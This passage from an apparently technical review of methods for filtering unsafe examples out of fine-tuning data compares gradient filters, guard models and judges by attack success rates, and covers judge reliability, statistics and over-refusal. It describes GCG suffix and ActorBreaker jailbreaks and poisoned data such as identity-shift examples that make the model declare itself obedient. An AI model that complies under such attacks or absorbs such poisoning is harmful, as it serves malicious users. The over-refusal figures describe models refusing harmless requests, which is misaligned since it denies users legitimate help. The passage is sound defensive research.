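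Two curves also fit these mixtures unusually well because blunt harmful answers are so different from dialogue summaries. In a set like Dolly, examples may weaken refusal to varying degrees without forming a separate group. The one-curve rule would then start by removing around 2%, and the provider might need many searches to reach a useful cutoff.

Each search adds another training run, so scoring and one search can increase a four-epoch job to about nine epochs. That is practical for 1,000 examples but not for a large mixture.

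### When further removal makes the model less safe

Reddy and colleagues removed between 5% and 40% of the examples in Tulu 3, the public collection from which they made SafeTulu, using either their gradient filter or the language-model judge. They then trained Llama 3.2 1B on the rest. To measure the attack success rate (ASR), they used GCG, an attack that appends a string of characters to each harmful request and adjusts the string to make the model comply. The table gives the average of three training runs with its standard error.

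| Share removed | ASR, gradient filter | ASR, judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% ± 1.5 | 38.0% ± 1.5 |
| 5% | 35.0% ± 1.5 | 36.3% ± 1.9 |
| 10% | 33.7% ± 1.2 | 35.0% ± 1.5 |
| 20% | 30.3% ± 0.3 | 39.0% ± 1.6 |
| 40% | 39.0% ± 0.6 | 43.0% ± 2.5 |

The gradient filter lowered the ASR by up to 20%, but removing another 188,000 examples brought it back to 39.0%. Both changes are large compared with the variation between runs. The judge's results are less certain. Its best figure, 35.0%, is only 1.4 standard errors below the unfiltered 38.0%, so the judge may not have helped at any cutoff. The judge's rise in ASR to 43.0% is more convincing.

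Reddy and colleagues propose that each filter eventually runs out of data that degrade safety and starts to remove harmless-looking data that support safety. On this view, the judge reaches that point after removing about 10% of the examples, and the gradient filter after removing about 20%.

The removal rates by source give the idea some support. They come from the 20% cut, so a filter that ignored where examples came from would remove about 20% of the examples from each source.

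| Source within Tulu 3 | Gradient filter | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded answers | 54.2% | 87.5% |
| WildGuardMix (safety data) | 41.0% | 44.3% |
| WildJailbreak (safety data) | 39.4% | 32.8% |
| No Robots (general instructions) | 31.9% | 20.2% |
| FLAN (many language tasks) | 22.1% | 17.0% |
| WildChat (chatbot conversations) | 18.7% | 28.2% |
| CodeAlpaca (code) | 17.3% | 15.5% |
| Aya (multilingual) | 11.7% | 19.2% |
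| PersonaHub | 9.2% | 15.5% |
| NuminaMath (maths) | 7.9% | 15.4% |

Both filters removed safety data well above the average rate. The gradient filter deleted at least one plain refusal. Reddy and colleagues point out that the judge can penalise a pair with an unsafe prompt even if the response looks harmless by itself, so it can delete refusals too. They give no count of refusals, so the rates only suggest how many safe demonstrations each filter removed.

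The same figures also make the explanation harder to accept, because the gradient filter gave its lowest ASR at the 20% cut, when it had already removed about 40% of the two safety sources. Either losing those examples did little harm, or the benefit of the other deletions outweighed it. The explanation requires deleting the next 20% to have had a different effect, and removal rates for the 40% cut would help settle whether it did.

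If the judge flagged only about 5% of Tulu 3, as its flat removal rates suggest, then seven eighths of the examples in its 40% cut were chosen at random from those it did not flag. Random selection would remove helpful and harmful examples in proportion to how common each was in that group.

Training length is another possible cause. Reddy and colleagues list only one length, 2,297 steps. If every run used it, a model trained on 60% of the data saw each remaining example about 1.7 times as often as a model trained on all of it, which could strengthen any harm those examples do. Removing a random 20% left the ASR at 40.0%, so this effect is small at that cutoff, but removing a random 40% would be a better test. Returning the deleted refusals to the 60% set and training again would test the proposed explanation most directly.

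Using a single cutoff for a whole mixture also changes its makeup. Within WildChat, the gradient filter removed examples in major languages other than English at only 0.26 to 0.65 times WildChat's average rate, so it removed English examples at an above-average rate. A developer who needs a certain balance of languages or tasks could set a separate cutoff for each source.

### Choosing a cutoff in practice

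For a customer upload of about 1,000 examples, a provider can afford to retrain several times, and people can read the doubtful cases. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Before filtering, set the highest acceptable ASR and the lowest acceptable score on the customer's task.
2. Fine-tune on the full upload and test the model. Score the examples with the original, safe model even if it passes, because a backdoor can hide from the test.
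3. Plot the scores. If they form two groups, put the cutoff between them. If they form one, start at two standard deviations above the mean.
4. Read the examples on both sides of the cutoff, where mistakes are most likely, and put back any refusals of harmful requests.
5. Retrain the original model and repeat both tests. Lower the cutoff if the model is unsafe, or raise it if the model does the task poorly.
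6. Reject the upload if two or three searches fail. If more than half of the examples are openly harmful, rejecting it at once is simpler than cleaning it.

For a dataset of a million examples, the developer should first identify the refusals, for instance with WildGuard's refusal label, check a sample by hand, and then exempt the refusals from removal. The developer only needs to score the data once, because the same scores work for every cutoff. Training takes more compute than scoring, so the developer should use a small model to compare cutoffs.

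The developer can train that model several times after removing 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the examples, and compare the results with those from removing the same amounts at random. The best choice is the smallest cut that gives an ASR not clearly higher than the lowest one found. For Llama 3.2 1B, a developer following this rule would remove 20% with the gradient filter and nothing with the judge. If the judge does find openly harmful examples, the developer can remove those based on their grades instead of removing a fixed percentage.

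Before training the full-size model, the developer should check how much of each source the chosen cutoff removes and read a sample of the removed examples from any source that loses far more than average. The best cutoff for a small model may not be the best for a large one, so the full-size model still needs its own safety and usefulness tests.

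## Retraining on the filtered data and measuring attack success

A filter is useful if a model trained on the filtered data refuses harmful requests more reliably and still does its task well. Counting the planted examples that a detector finds can't show this, so researchers train the same model on the filtered data, give it harmful requests and measure its attack success rate (ASR). The result depends on many choices, some of which can change the ASR more than the filter does.

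### The models to train

The test needs several models, all with the same starting weights and the same training settings.

| Training set | Purpose |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | Safety before fine-tuning |
| The full set | The damage that a filter should prevent |
| The full set minus random examples | The effect of simply training on less data |
| The full set minus a filter's picks (one model per filter) | The effect of the filter |
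| The clean set, where researchers know it | The result of a perfect filter |

The third row is the random-removal control, which removes as many examples as the filter does, but picks them at random. The filter's benefit is only what it achieves beyond this control. In Wu and colleagues' experiment with Gemma 2 27B, random removal alone lowered the ASR by almost 13 points. Drawing the random examples several times helps, since one draw may happen to contain unusually harmful or helpful ones.

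A control that removes the same number of random examples may not remove the same amount of text. The Alpaca answers that LARF ranked worst for Llama 3.1 were about two and a half times as long as the average, so removing them also removes a lot of training text. A stricter control would delete random examples of similar length. If that worked as well as the filter, the filter would be doing little more than finding long answers, which takes less compute to do directly.

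Researchers know the clean set only when they planted the unsafe examples themselves. It should contain everything except those examples, including any safe demonstrations.

### Training settings and repeated runs

Fine-tuning with a very low learning rate barely changes the model, so it stays safe on any dataset, while a very high rate may make it lose its refusals on all of them. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing the settings that perform best on the task, as an ordinary developer would. The tester should then use those settings for every dataset, because tuning them separately would mix the effects of the filter and the tuning.

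The tester should also decide in advance how many passes over the data to make, because anyone who picks the stopping point after seeing the results could make a filter look better or worse than it is. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on Alpaca and Dolly for five passes, and harmfulness either rose or stayed level as training continued. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who mostly used tasks with checkable answers, found that safety usually got worse in the first two passes and then recovered.

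Filtering also shortens training. If a filter removes 20% of the examples and the number of passes stays the same, the model gets 20% fewer updates. Fewer updates may do less damage, even when the data is ordinary. The tester can instead keep the number of updates fixed, but then the model trains on each remaining example more often. Either choice is reasonable if the random-removal control follows the same rule.

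Two training runs with identical data and settings produce different models because the random seed changes the order of the examples and other chance elements of training. Fraser and colleagues trained five models with different seeds for each combination of model and dataset, then tested them on the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench. The spread was widest for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, which complied with between 73% and 82% of the requests after four passes over the Dolly dataset. Some of this spread came from randomness in generating the answers. With only one run of each, a score of 82% without filtering and 73% with it would not show that the filter had any effect.

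Averaging out the variation between training runs takes more runs, not more test prompts. A range of nine points across five runs suggests a standard deviation of about four points. With that much variation, comparing five filtered models with five unfiltered ones would reliably detect a difference of about eight points. This estimate is pessimistic because most combinations in the study varied less. If five runs per dataset cost too much for a large model, a small model can provide a rough estimate of the variation.

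### Choosing test prompts

The test prompts must not appear in the training data, word for word or as close paraphrases. Otherwise the model may repeat an answer it has memorised, and removing that example will make the filter look better than it is.

The test prompts must also ask for something harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, inspected 160 "harmful" prompts from a large comparison of jailbreaks. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how adult websites' paid subscriptions work. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities. A model that answers such questions gets a high ASR even though answering them is not a safety failure.

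Different prompt sets can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school maths problems. The fine-tuned model was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of requests with clearly harmful intent. Developers who test a filter on only one prompt set can't know whether the result would hold on another.

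The tester can send the requests as they are or add an attack, such as the GCG suffixes that Reddy and colleagues used. Plain requests measure what an ordinary user with bad intentions would get. But if every model refuses nearly all of them, the results can't distinguish a good filter from a useless one. Adding an attack makes the differences visible, unless the attack always succeeds and every model scores close to 100%.

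### Sampling answers

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable word. Fraser and colleagues describe one model that was asked twice for an insult aimed at Asian students. It rebuked the user once and wrote the abuse the other time. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average harmfulness of their Llama models but made no clear difference to their Mistral models.

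Setting the temperature to 0 makes results repeatable, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour being measured. He recommends sampling several answers to each question and averaging the scores. In his worked example, two answers per question reduce the variance of the overall score by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

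Averaging several answers is very different from counting a request as successful if any answer complies. Suppose a model complies with a certain request 2% of the time. With one answer, the request contributes 0.02 to the expected count of successes. With fifty answers and the "any" rule, it contributes

$$1-(1-0.02)^{50}\approx 0.64$$

Chouldechova and colleagues demonstrated the effect of repeated sampling on Llama 2 7B. They sent it the 160 prompts without any jailbreak, sampled fifty answers to each at a high temperature, and counted a prompt as a success if any answer succeeded. This gave an ASR of 83%. The original comparison had reported 31% for the same prompts with one answer each, though it used a different judge. Both sampling rules are useful, since a determined attacker can ask fifty times. But if a tester samples one answer per prompt from the model trained on filtered data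 and counts any success among several from the unfiltered one, the sampling rules could account for the difference in ASR.

### Judging the answers

A retraining test can produce thousands of answers, so researchers usually have another model judge them. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human verdicts on the same 596 answers. One was a classifier trained for this purpose with the HarmBench prompts, and the others were small general chat models given a short instruction. People considered about 45% of the answers harmful. The last column, calculated from Gao's figures, gives the attack success rate (ASR) that each judge would have reported.

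| Judge | Harmful answers it caught | Flagged answers that were harmful | ASR it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 83.5% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 81.0% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 94.0% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 88.9% | 3% |

The answers are the same in every row, but the reported ASR ranges from 3% to 53%. Gao did not tune the instruction, and larger models would probably do better. Still, readers can't compare ASRs from different papers unless the judges agree. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) also reports that the ASR can depend more on the judge than on the attack.

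Using the same judge for every model is necessary but may not be enough. Chouldechova and colleagues write the measured ASR as

$$\text{measured ASR}=r\,\alpha+f\,(1-\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the true ASR, $r$ is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and $f$ is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. In their example, two models each comply with half of the requests, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from both. For one model it catches 76% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, giving a measured ASR of 46%. For the other, the figures are 90% and 30%, and the measured ASR is 60%. A filter could cause such a difference by changing the style or length of a model's answers.

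A judge's false alarms matter most when the filter works well. Gao's figures imply that the HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of harmless answers. Suppose a filter lowers the true ASR from 45% to 5% and the classifier's error rates stay the same. The measured ASR would be 53% before filtering and 20% afterwards, making the filter look much less effective than it is.

Gao suggests correcting the ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful. That works before filtering, since 53% times 0.835 is about 44%. But precision falls when harmful answers become rare, and the same multiplication afterwards gives 17% instead of 5%. Solving the equation above for $\alpha$ avoids this:

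$$\alpha=\frac{\text{measured ASR}-f}{r-f}$$

This recovers the 5%, provided $r$ and $f$ are right for the model being tested. To estimate them, people need to label a sample of answers from each model, ideally without knowing which model wrote each answer. A filtered model may mostly give plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so its $f$ could be much lower than 16%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which used 6,642 human-labelled answers from models under attack, provides the most discouraging evidence about judges. On a balanced subset, four judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, were only slightly more accurate than chance. Averaging several judges didn't help because they tended to make the same mistakes. However, the test was unusually hard because it included only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, and people agreed with that judge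 on just 22% of them. Judges should do much better on an ordinary retraining test, which includes many plain refusals. The result is more relevant when the tester adds a strong attack or generates many answers and counts the attack as successful if any one is judged harmful, since both give the judge more chances to raise a false alarm.

The tester must also choose what the judge checks. SORRY-Bench's own judge checks whether the answer fulfils the request, while Llama Guard 3 checks whether the content is harmful. A model can comply without producing harmful content. One of Fraser and colleagues' models, for instance, answered a request for insults with a mild remark about the economy. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained the smallest Llama model on Alpaca, the harmfulness measured by Llama Guard fell between the first and fifth passes through the data, while compliance rose overall.

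### Usefulness and over-refusal

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0%, and so does a model that produces only gibberish, if the judge correctly scores gibberish as a failed attack. A retraining test therefore needs at least two more measurements.

Two other measures are performance on the fine-tuning task, such as accuracy on unseen maths problems, and over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. XSTest, a common test for over-refusal, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. A filter that leaves many refusals in the data but removes helpful answers to alarming-sounding questions could both lower the attack success rate and raise over-refusal.

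Vishnubhotla and colleagues also recommend checking whether the answers to the safety prompts make sense, which they do using perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts a text. One Qwen model's harmfulness score rose from 27.0% to 48.7% after training on multiple-choice science questions, probably because Llama Guard 3 marked many of its single-letter answers as unsafe. Reading twenty answers would also reveal this problem.

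### How many prompts a comparison needs

If a model complies with a share $p$ of $n$ independent prompts, the standard error of the attack success rate (ASR) is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of $p$, although very small samples and rates near 0% or 100% need a more accurate formula.

Comparing two models takes more prompts than people tend to expect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

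$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

prompts. For 45% against 55%, the bracket is 0.495 and the answer is about 390. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

This formula assumes that each model gets different prompts. In a retraining test, all the models usually answer the same ones, and a request that one model refuses is often one that the others refuse too. The tester can use this by comparing the models prompt by prompt. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the matching formula, which replaces the bracket with

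$$p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)-2\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' results. With a correlation of 0.5, the number of prompts falls from 390 to about 195. On 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, the paired method needed a median of 2.15 times fewer questions. Kotawala also warns about a tempting shortcut. Several standard calculators return a number of prompts that, when multiplied by $1-\rho$, comes out at only half of what the paired test needs.

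Similar prompts provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If a tester rewrites each of 40 requests in ten ways, the ten versions of each request will tend to succeed or fail together, so the 400 results aren't independent. Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the groups, which made it three times as large on one reading test. Several answers to one prompt should also be grouped, not counted as separate prompts.

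### DABUF's retraining results

Pan and colleagues tested DABUF, their gradient filter, by removing the 100 examples that each detector ranked highest and retraining Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on the remaining data. They used 30 test prompts from ToxicChat and 20 from XSTest-Response, the two datasets that the planted examples came from. The table gives the number of successful prompts, with the attack success rate (ASR) in brackets.

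| Training set | Llama, ToxicChat | Llama, XSTest-Response | Gemma, ToxicChat | Gemma, XSTest-Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 28 (93.3%) | 10 (50%) | 27 (90.0%) | 20 (100%) |
| Ordinary pairs only | 20 (66.7%) | 0 (0%) | 25 (83.3%) | 14 (70%) |
| Filtered by OpenAI's moderation API | 29 (96.7%) | 5 (25%) | 27 (90.0%) | 9 (45%) |
| Filtered by GradSafe | 28 (93.3%) | 5 (25%) | 26 (86.7%) | 12 (60%) |
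| Filtered by WildGuard | 27 (90.0%) | 3 (15%) | 24 (80.0%) | 4 (20%) |
| Filtered by Llama Guard 3 | 27 (90.0%) | 10 (50%) | 27 (90.0%) | 6 (30%) |
| Filtered by DABUF | 26 (86.7%) | 1 (5%) | 20 (66.7%) | 3 (15%) |

For Llama on ToxicChat, DABUF's 86.7% and WildGuard's 90.0% differ by one prompt out of 30. The 95% interval for DABUF's 26 out of 30 runs from about 70% to 95%, which includes every other filter's result except 96.7%. An unpaired comparison would need about 1,450 prompts per model to detect a true difference between these two rates. With 30 prompts, it can reliably detect only differences of about 36 points or more when the rates are near 50%.

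DABUF has the lowest ASR of the five filters in all four columns, which is better evidence in its favor than any individual gap. If the filters were equally good and the columns independent, DABUF would come first in all four about one time in 600. But its lead over the next best filter is at most four prompts, so the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

The results on XSTest-Response include a much larger gap. With Llama, DABUF and Llama Guard 3 each removed 57 of the planted examples and 43 others, leaving eight or nine unsafe examples in the data. Yet the retrained model complied with 10 of the 20 test prompts after Llama Guard's filtering and only one after DABUF's. If the two retrained models were equally safe, chance differences in the prompts would produce a gap this large in only about one in 300 comparisons.

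Pan and colleagues attribute their results to DABUF's focus on the examples that contribute most to unsafe behaviour. If they are right, the few examples that Llama Guard missed did much more damage than the few that DABUF missed. The moderation API's result makes this harder to believe. The API found only 19 of the planted examples and left more than 40 in the data, but the model trained on that data complied with just five prompts. For the explanation to hold, the eight or nine examples that Llama Guard missed would have to do at least as much damage as the 40 or so that the API missed.

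The 43 other examples that each filter removed may also matter. If Llama Guard removed many safe demonstrations and DABUF removed few, the model would have lost more of its refusal training after Llama Guard's filtering. A text that names a crime and declines to help with it seems likely to be borderline for a guard model. But *DATE-LM* found that gradient methods also rank many safe demonstrations highly, so DABUF may have removed just as many.

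Variation between training runs could account for part of the gap. In Fraser and colleagues' experiments, changing the seed moved the result by at most nine points, far less than the 45-point gap. However, Pan and colleagues updated the weights after every example, which makes training noisier than Fraser and colleagues' batches of 64. They report only one result for each dataset and model, and they don't name their judge, whose mistakes could matter when each answer is worth five points.

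A few more training runs would separate these explanations. The most useful step would be to train each version several times with different seeds. If the gap remained, researchers could swap the filters' mistakes:

| | 43 other removals by Llama Guard | 43 other removals by DABUF |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama Guard's missed unsafe examples stay in** | Original Llama Guard result | New run |
| **DABUF's missed unsafe examples stay in** | New run | Original DABUF result |

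If the ASR varied by row, the missed unsafe examples would be responsible, and if it varied by column, the harmless examples that the filters deleted would be. People could remove the doubt about the judge by reading all 20 answers from each model.

Pan and colleagues did not include a random-removal control. Removing a random 100 of the nearly 41,800 examples would probably have removed no planted ones, and it would have shortened training by only 0.2%. The control would therefore have amounted to training on the full set again, which would have provided the measurement of run-to-run variation that the experiment lacks.

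### What the safe demonstrations contributed

After training on the data filtered by DABUF, Gemma complied with 66.7% of the ToxicChat prompts, compared with 83.3% after training on ordinary pairs alone. Surprisingly, the filtered data seems to have produced a safer model, even though it still contained 45 unsafe examples and the ordinary pairs contained no planted ones.

The difference on ToxicChat is only five prompts, which could be chance, but on XSTest-Response it is three successes against 14, which is very unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of prompts. Every other filter also gave Gemma a lower attack success rate on XSTest-Response than training on ordinary pairs did.

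The safe demonstrations are the likely reason. The set of ordinary pairs contains none, whereas DABUF can have removed at most 48 of the 127 in the ToxicChat set and 47 of the 121 in the other, so at least 74 remained in each filtered set. GradSafe, which scores only prompts, gave Gemma the highest ASR of any filter on XSTest-Response.

Safe demonstrations would matter even more if the starting model had never learned to refuse. "Gemma-2-9B" normally means the version without safety training, and a 70% ASR after training on harmless data is consistent with that. If Pan and colleagues used this version, the planted demonstrations may have provided most of its refusal training. Llama's results differ, since training on ordinary pairs alone gave it the lowest ASR on both sets of prompts.

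The evaluation lacks a model trained on the ordinary pairs plus all the safe demonstrations. A perfect filter would leave exactly this data, so it is the proper clean set. Comparing that model with one trained only on the ordinary pairs would measure the effect of the safe demonstrations, and comparing it with DABUF's result would measure the effect of the remaining unsafe examples. Pan and colleagues report no measure of usefulness or over-refusal for these models, so it's unclear whether the safer Gemma had become reluctant to answer harmless questions.

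### Tests by fine-tuning providers

Providers such as Microsoft and OpenAI run their own version of this test before releasing a customer's model, according to their documentation. Fraser and colleagues recorded one of OpenAI's tests when they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini in 2025. The job log shows that OpenAI evaluated the new model against its usage policies for about 13 minutes before enabling it.

Fraser and colleagues found that their fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini models were on average safer than the original, while all their open models had become less safe. A test that only passes or fails a model would not by itself explain this result. The researchers suspect that OpenAI may have added safety measures during training or screened the answers afterwards. An outside researcher who runs a retraining test on a commercial service therefore measures the provider's defences along with the filter.

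A provider that filters and retrains until a model passes, as GradShield does, may also accept an unsafe model by chance. Suppose the provider tests each model on 100 prompts and accepts at most five successful attacks. A model with a true ASR of 10% would pass about 6% of the time. If the provider trained three such models and their results were independent, at least one would pass about 16% of the time. The provider can guard against this by testing the passing model once more on prompts not used in the search.

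## What retraining experiments have found

Four retraining experiments have compared filters that read an example's text with filters that use a model's gradients or activations, with conflicting results. A gradient filter did best by a clear margin in two of them and led in a third, though that test was too small to trust. In the fourth, a language-model judge removed the problem completely, while a gradient method did hardly better than random deletion. The experiments used different bad data, which probably explains much of the conflict.

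### GradShield on small uploads

Hu and colleagues tested GradShield on the sort of file a customer might upload. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on files that each held 1,000 dialogues with summaries, plus 100 bad examples. In some files the bad examples were direct answers to harmful questions. In others they were exchanges from Anthropic's adversarial testing, or identity-shift data, where the response declares the model obedient and then does a harmless task. After training, they asked the model 100 harmful questions and counted an answer as a successful attack if it contained no refusal phrase.

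| Defence | Direct harmful answers | Anthropic's exchanges | Identity-shift data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 16% | 75% ± 12 |
| OpenAI's moderation API | 75% | 21% | 29% ± 14 |
| Llama Guard | 7% | 11% | 53% ± 25 |
| SEAL | 98% | 15% | not tested |
| GradShield | 1% | 6% | 1% ± 1 |
| No filter, safe demonstrations added | 93% | 0% | 8% ± 4 |

The ± figures are standard deviations over five training runs, and the other two columns have no measure of spread. The original model complied with at most 4% of the questions.

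GradShield's result on direct harmful answers was similar when Hu and colleagues changed the model or the task. Three other models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, complied with 96% to 99% of the questions when trained on unfiltered data and with 0% or 1% when the data was filtered first. When news classification, school maths or science questions replaced the dialogue summaries, the attack success rate (ASR) after GradShield was between 0% and 5%. The models trained on filtered data did their tasks about as well as those trained on unfiltered data, differing by at most four points on 100 test cases.

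The experiment has no control that removes examples at random, but this hardly matters because deleting 100 of the 1,100 examples at random would leave about 91 of the harmful ones. The attack success rate would almost certainly stay near 98%.

Counting refusal phrases is a crude measure. The list includes "do not", so an answer that advises a burglar "do not leave fingerprints" would count as a refusal. GPT-4.1 also graded the answers for harm from 1 to 5. For the direct harmful answers, its grades rank the filters in the same order as the ASRs: 4.96 without filtering, 3.86 after the moderation API, 1.21 after Llama Guard and 1.04 after GradShield. For Anthropic's exchanges, GradShield has the lower ASR but Llama Guard has the lower harm grade, 1.12 against 1.20. Those exchanges are a poor test of any filter because they did little damage even without filtering, with a harm grade of 1.31.

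SEAL's 98% is hard to interpret. Shen and colleagues had found that SEAL improved safety, but they used a fine-tuning set about a hundred times larger and took their safe examples from the same source as the good data. Hu and colleagues describe how they set up the other defences but not how they set up SEAL, so a poor choice of safe examples could explain the result.

### Why the two content filters change places

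Llama Guard flags text that falls into a hazard category, and a direct answer to a harmful question is the clearest case. It must have removed nearly all of these answers, since the attack success rate was 7%. The moderation API evidently left many more in the data.

The damage done by the harmful examples that the API misses seems to vary a lot by task. On the four other tasks, the ASR after moderation ranged from 52% with school maths to 98% with the easier science questions. The harmful examples came from the same source each time, so the API should have missed a similar share of them. The 75% in the table is therefore one result from a wide range, though even 52% is far worse than Llama Guard's 7%.

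Identity-shift pairs don't belong to any hazard category, so a guard model that labels them safe is applying its definition correctly. Llama Guard may have removed none of them. The result with Llama Guard filtering was 53%, 22 points below the 75% without filtering, but the standard error of that difference is about 12 points because each condition had five runs and the results varied widely.

The moderation API's 29% ASR is hard to explain. Qi and colleagues found that an earlier version flagged none of their ten identity-shift examples, and Hu and colleagues' plot of moderation scores shows no separation between identity-shift data and harmless data. A filter that can't separate the two should have left the ASR near 75%. The drop is nearly six standard errors, so variation between runs doesn't explain it. Perhaps the API flagged a minority of the pairs, because talk of total submission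 can resemble sexual or abusive text, and removing those was enough to lower the ASR. Hu and colleagues don't report how many pairs were removed, which would settle this.

The two content filters differ by 24 points on identity-shift data, with a standard error of about 13, so their change in ranking could be due to chance. The experiment does show that Llama Guard went from nearly perfect to unreliable when the harm was no longer in the text, while GradShield worked in both cases.

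Adding 100 safe demonstrations worked better on identity-shift data than either content filter and didn't require deleting any data, but it was almost useless against direct harmful answers. Qi and colleagues had more success adding safe demonstrations on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Because these results differ, a developer can't count on safe demonstrations to offset openly harmful data.

### SafeTulu and a million ordinary examples

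Reddy and colleagues filtered Tulu 3, a public collection in which nobody had planted any data. They trained four models on SafeTulu, the 80% that their gradient filter kept. For comparison, they also separately removed 20% of Tulu 3 at random, with a language-model judge, and with He and colleagues' harmful-minus-safe gradient rule. Each figure below is the average of three training runs with its standard error.

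The first attack is GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to each harmful request.

| Model | Full Tulu 3 | Random removal | Judge | He and colleagues' rule | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% ± 0.7 | 52.0% ± 2.1 | 47.3% ± 1.2 | 46.3% ± 2.6 | 37.0% ± 1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% ± 1.5 | 40.0% ± 0.6 | 39.0% ± 1.6 | 35.3% ± 2.0 | 30.3% ± 0.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% ± 0.3 | 48.0% ± 1.0 | 46.3% ± 2.3 | 49.0% ± 1.2 | 41.3% ± 2.4 |
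| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% ± 0.3 | 9.7% ± 0.7 | 8.7% ± 0.7 | 9.3% ± 0.7 | 7.0% ± 0.6 |

The second attack, ActorBreaker, is a conversation that starts with innocent questions about people, organisations or objects connected with the harmful goal and moves towards the goal step by step. If the model refuses a question, the attack rewords it.

| Model | Full Tulu 3 | Random removal | Judge | He and colleagues' rule | SafeTulu |
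|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 43.0% ± 4.4 | 41.7% ± 2.7 | 39.7% ± 0.9 | 42.0% ± 2.6 | 36.3% ± 1.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 42.7% ± 0.7 | 43.3% ± 2.0 | 41.7% ± 0.3 | 43.3% ± 1.5 | 39.7% ± 0.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 47.0% ± 1.2 | 46.0% ± 0.6 | 45.7% ± 0.3 | 46.7% ± 0.7 | 43.3% ± 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.7% ± 1.5 | 43.7% ± 1.2 | 43.3% ± 1.5 | 41.3% ± 0.9 | 37.7% ± 2.3 |

SafeTulu gave the lowest ASR in all eight rows. Reddy and colleagues report a reduction of up to 22%. This is Qwen's relative reduction under GCG, from 47.7% to 37.0%, or 10.7 percentage points. The 8-billion-parameter Llama had a relative reduction of 40%, but its ASR was already low and fell by less than five points.

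Random removal is the fairer comparison. Under GCG, SafeTulu beat it by 7 to 15 points on the three small models and by 2.7 points on the larger Llama. Under ActorBreaker, SafeTulu led by 2.7 to 6 points, about two standard errors each time. None of those four gaps is convincing alone, but all four favor SafeTulu.

An ActorBreaker attack counts as successful if the automatic classifier marks any answer on any conversation path as unsafe, so false alarms probably inflate these success rates and hide part of the filter's benefit.

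Under GCG, the judge finished 1 to 5 points below random removal. It could hardly have done much better if about three quarters of the examples it deleted were in effect chosen at random, as the flat removal rates suggest. This is weak evidence against judges in general, because its rubric was based on whether a text suited a general audience.

He and colleagues' rule did surprisingly badly, given how well it had found damaging examples in Alpaca. This may be because of how Reddy and colleagues adapted it. He and colleagues had used only one kind of harm, whereas Reddy and colleagues averaged over every prompt in their reference collection that had both a safe and an unsafe response, which may have made the direction less specific. Reddy and colleagues' own filter avoided this by using clusters. The experiment therefore doesn't show that subtracting safe gradients is a bad idea, and clustering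 both sets of responses would test the idea better.

The experiment also leaves out the ASR of the four models before training on Tulu 3. If these were base models, as their names suggest, they had few refusals to lose. They would then have learned to refuse from Tulu 3, and somewhat better from SafeTulu. That result is useful to a developer building an assistant, but protecting the refusals of a finished chat model is a different problem.

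### Usefulness and over-refusal on SafeTulu

The safer models were not noticeably less capable. The larger Llama's accuracy on school maths was 67.5% after training on SafeTulu and 68.5% after training on the full set. On medical questions, it was 45.9% and 45.1%. Programming scores were nearly identical, and the largest change on any of the six tests was a gain of 2.3 points.

Safety filtering had little to do with Qwen's apparent gain in instruction following, from 37.2% to 46.1%, because removing data at random gave 45.2%. The unfiltered figure has a standard error of 7.4 points, so at least one of its three runs probably went badly.

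Over-refusal is more interesting. The next table gives the share of harmless but risky-sounding requests that each model refused, using the test set OR-Bench.

| Model | Full Tulu 3 | Random removal | Judge | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 65.3% ± 5.8 | 69.7% ± 2.1 | 69.2% ± 5.1 | 65.1% ± 3.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 70.9% ± 2.8 | 61.6% ± 0.8 | 70.0% ± 2.8 | 67.1% ± 1.5 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 49.5% ± 1.5 | 47.7% ± 3.3 | 57.3% ± 3.0 | 51.1% ± 1.0 |
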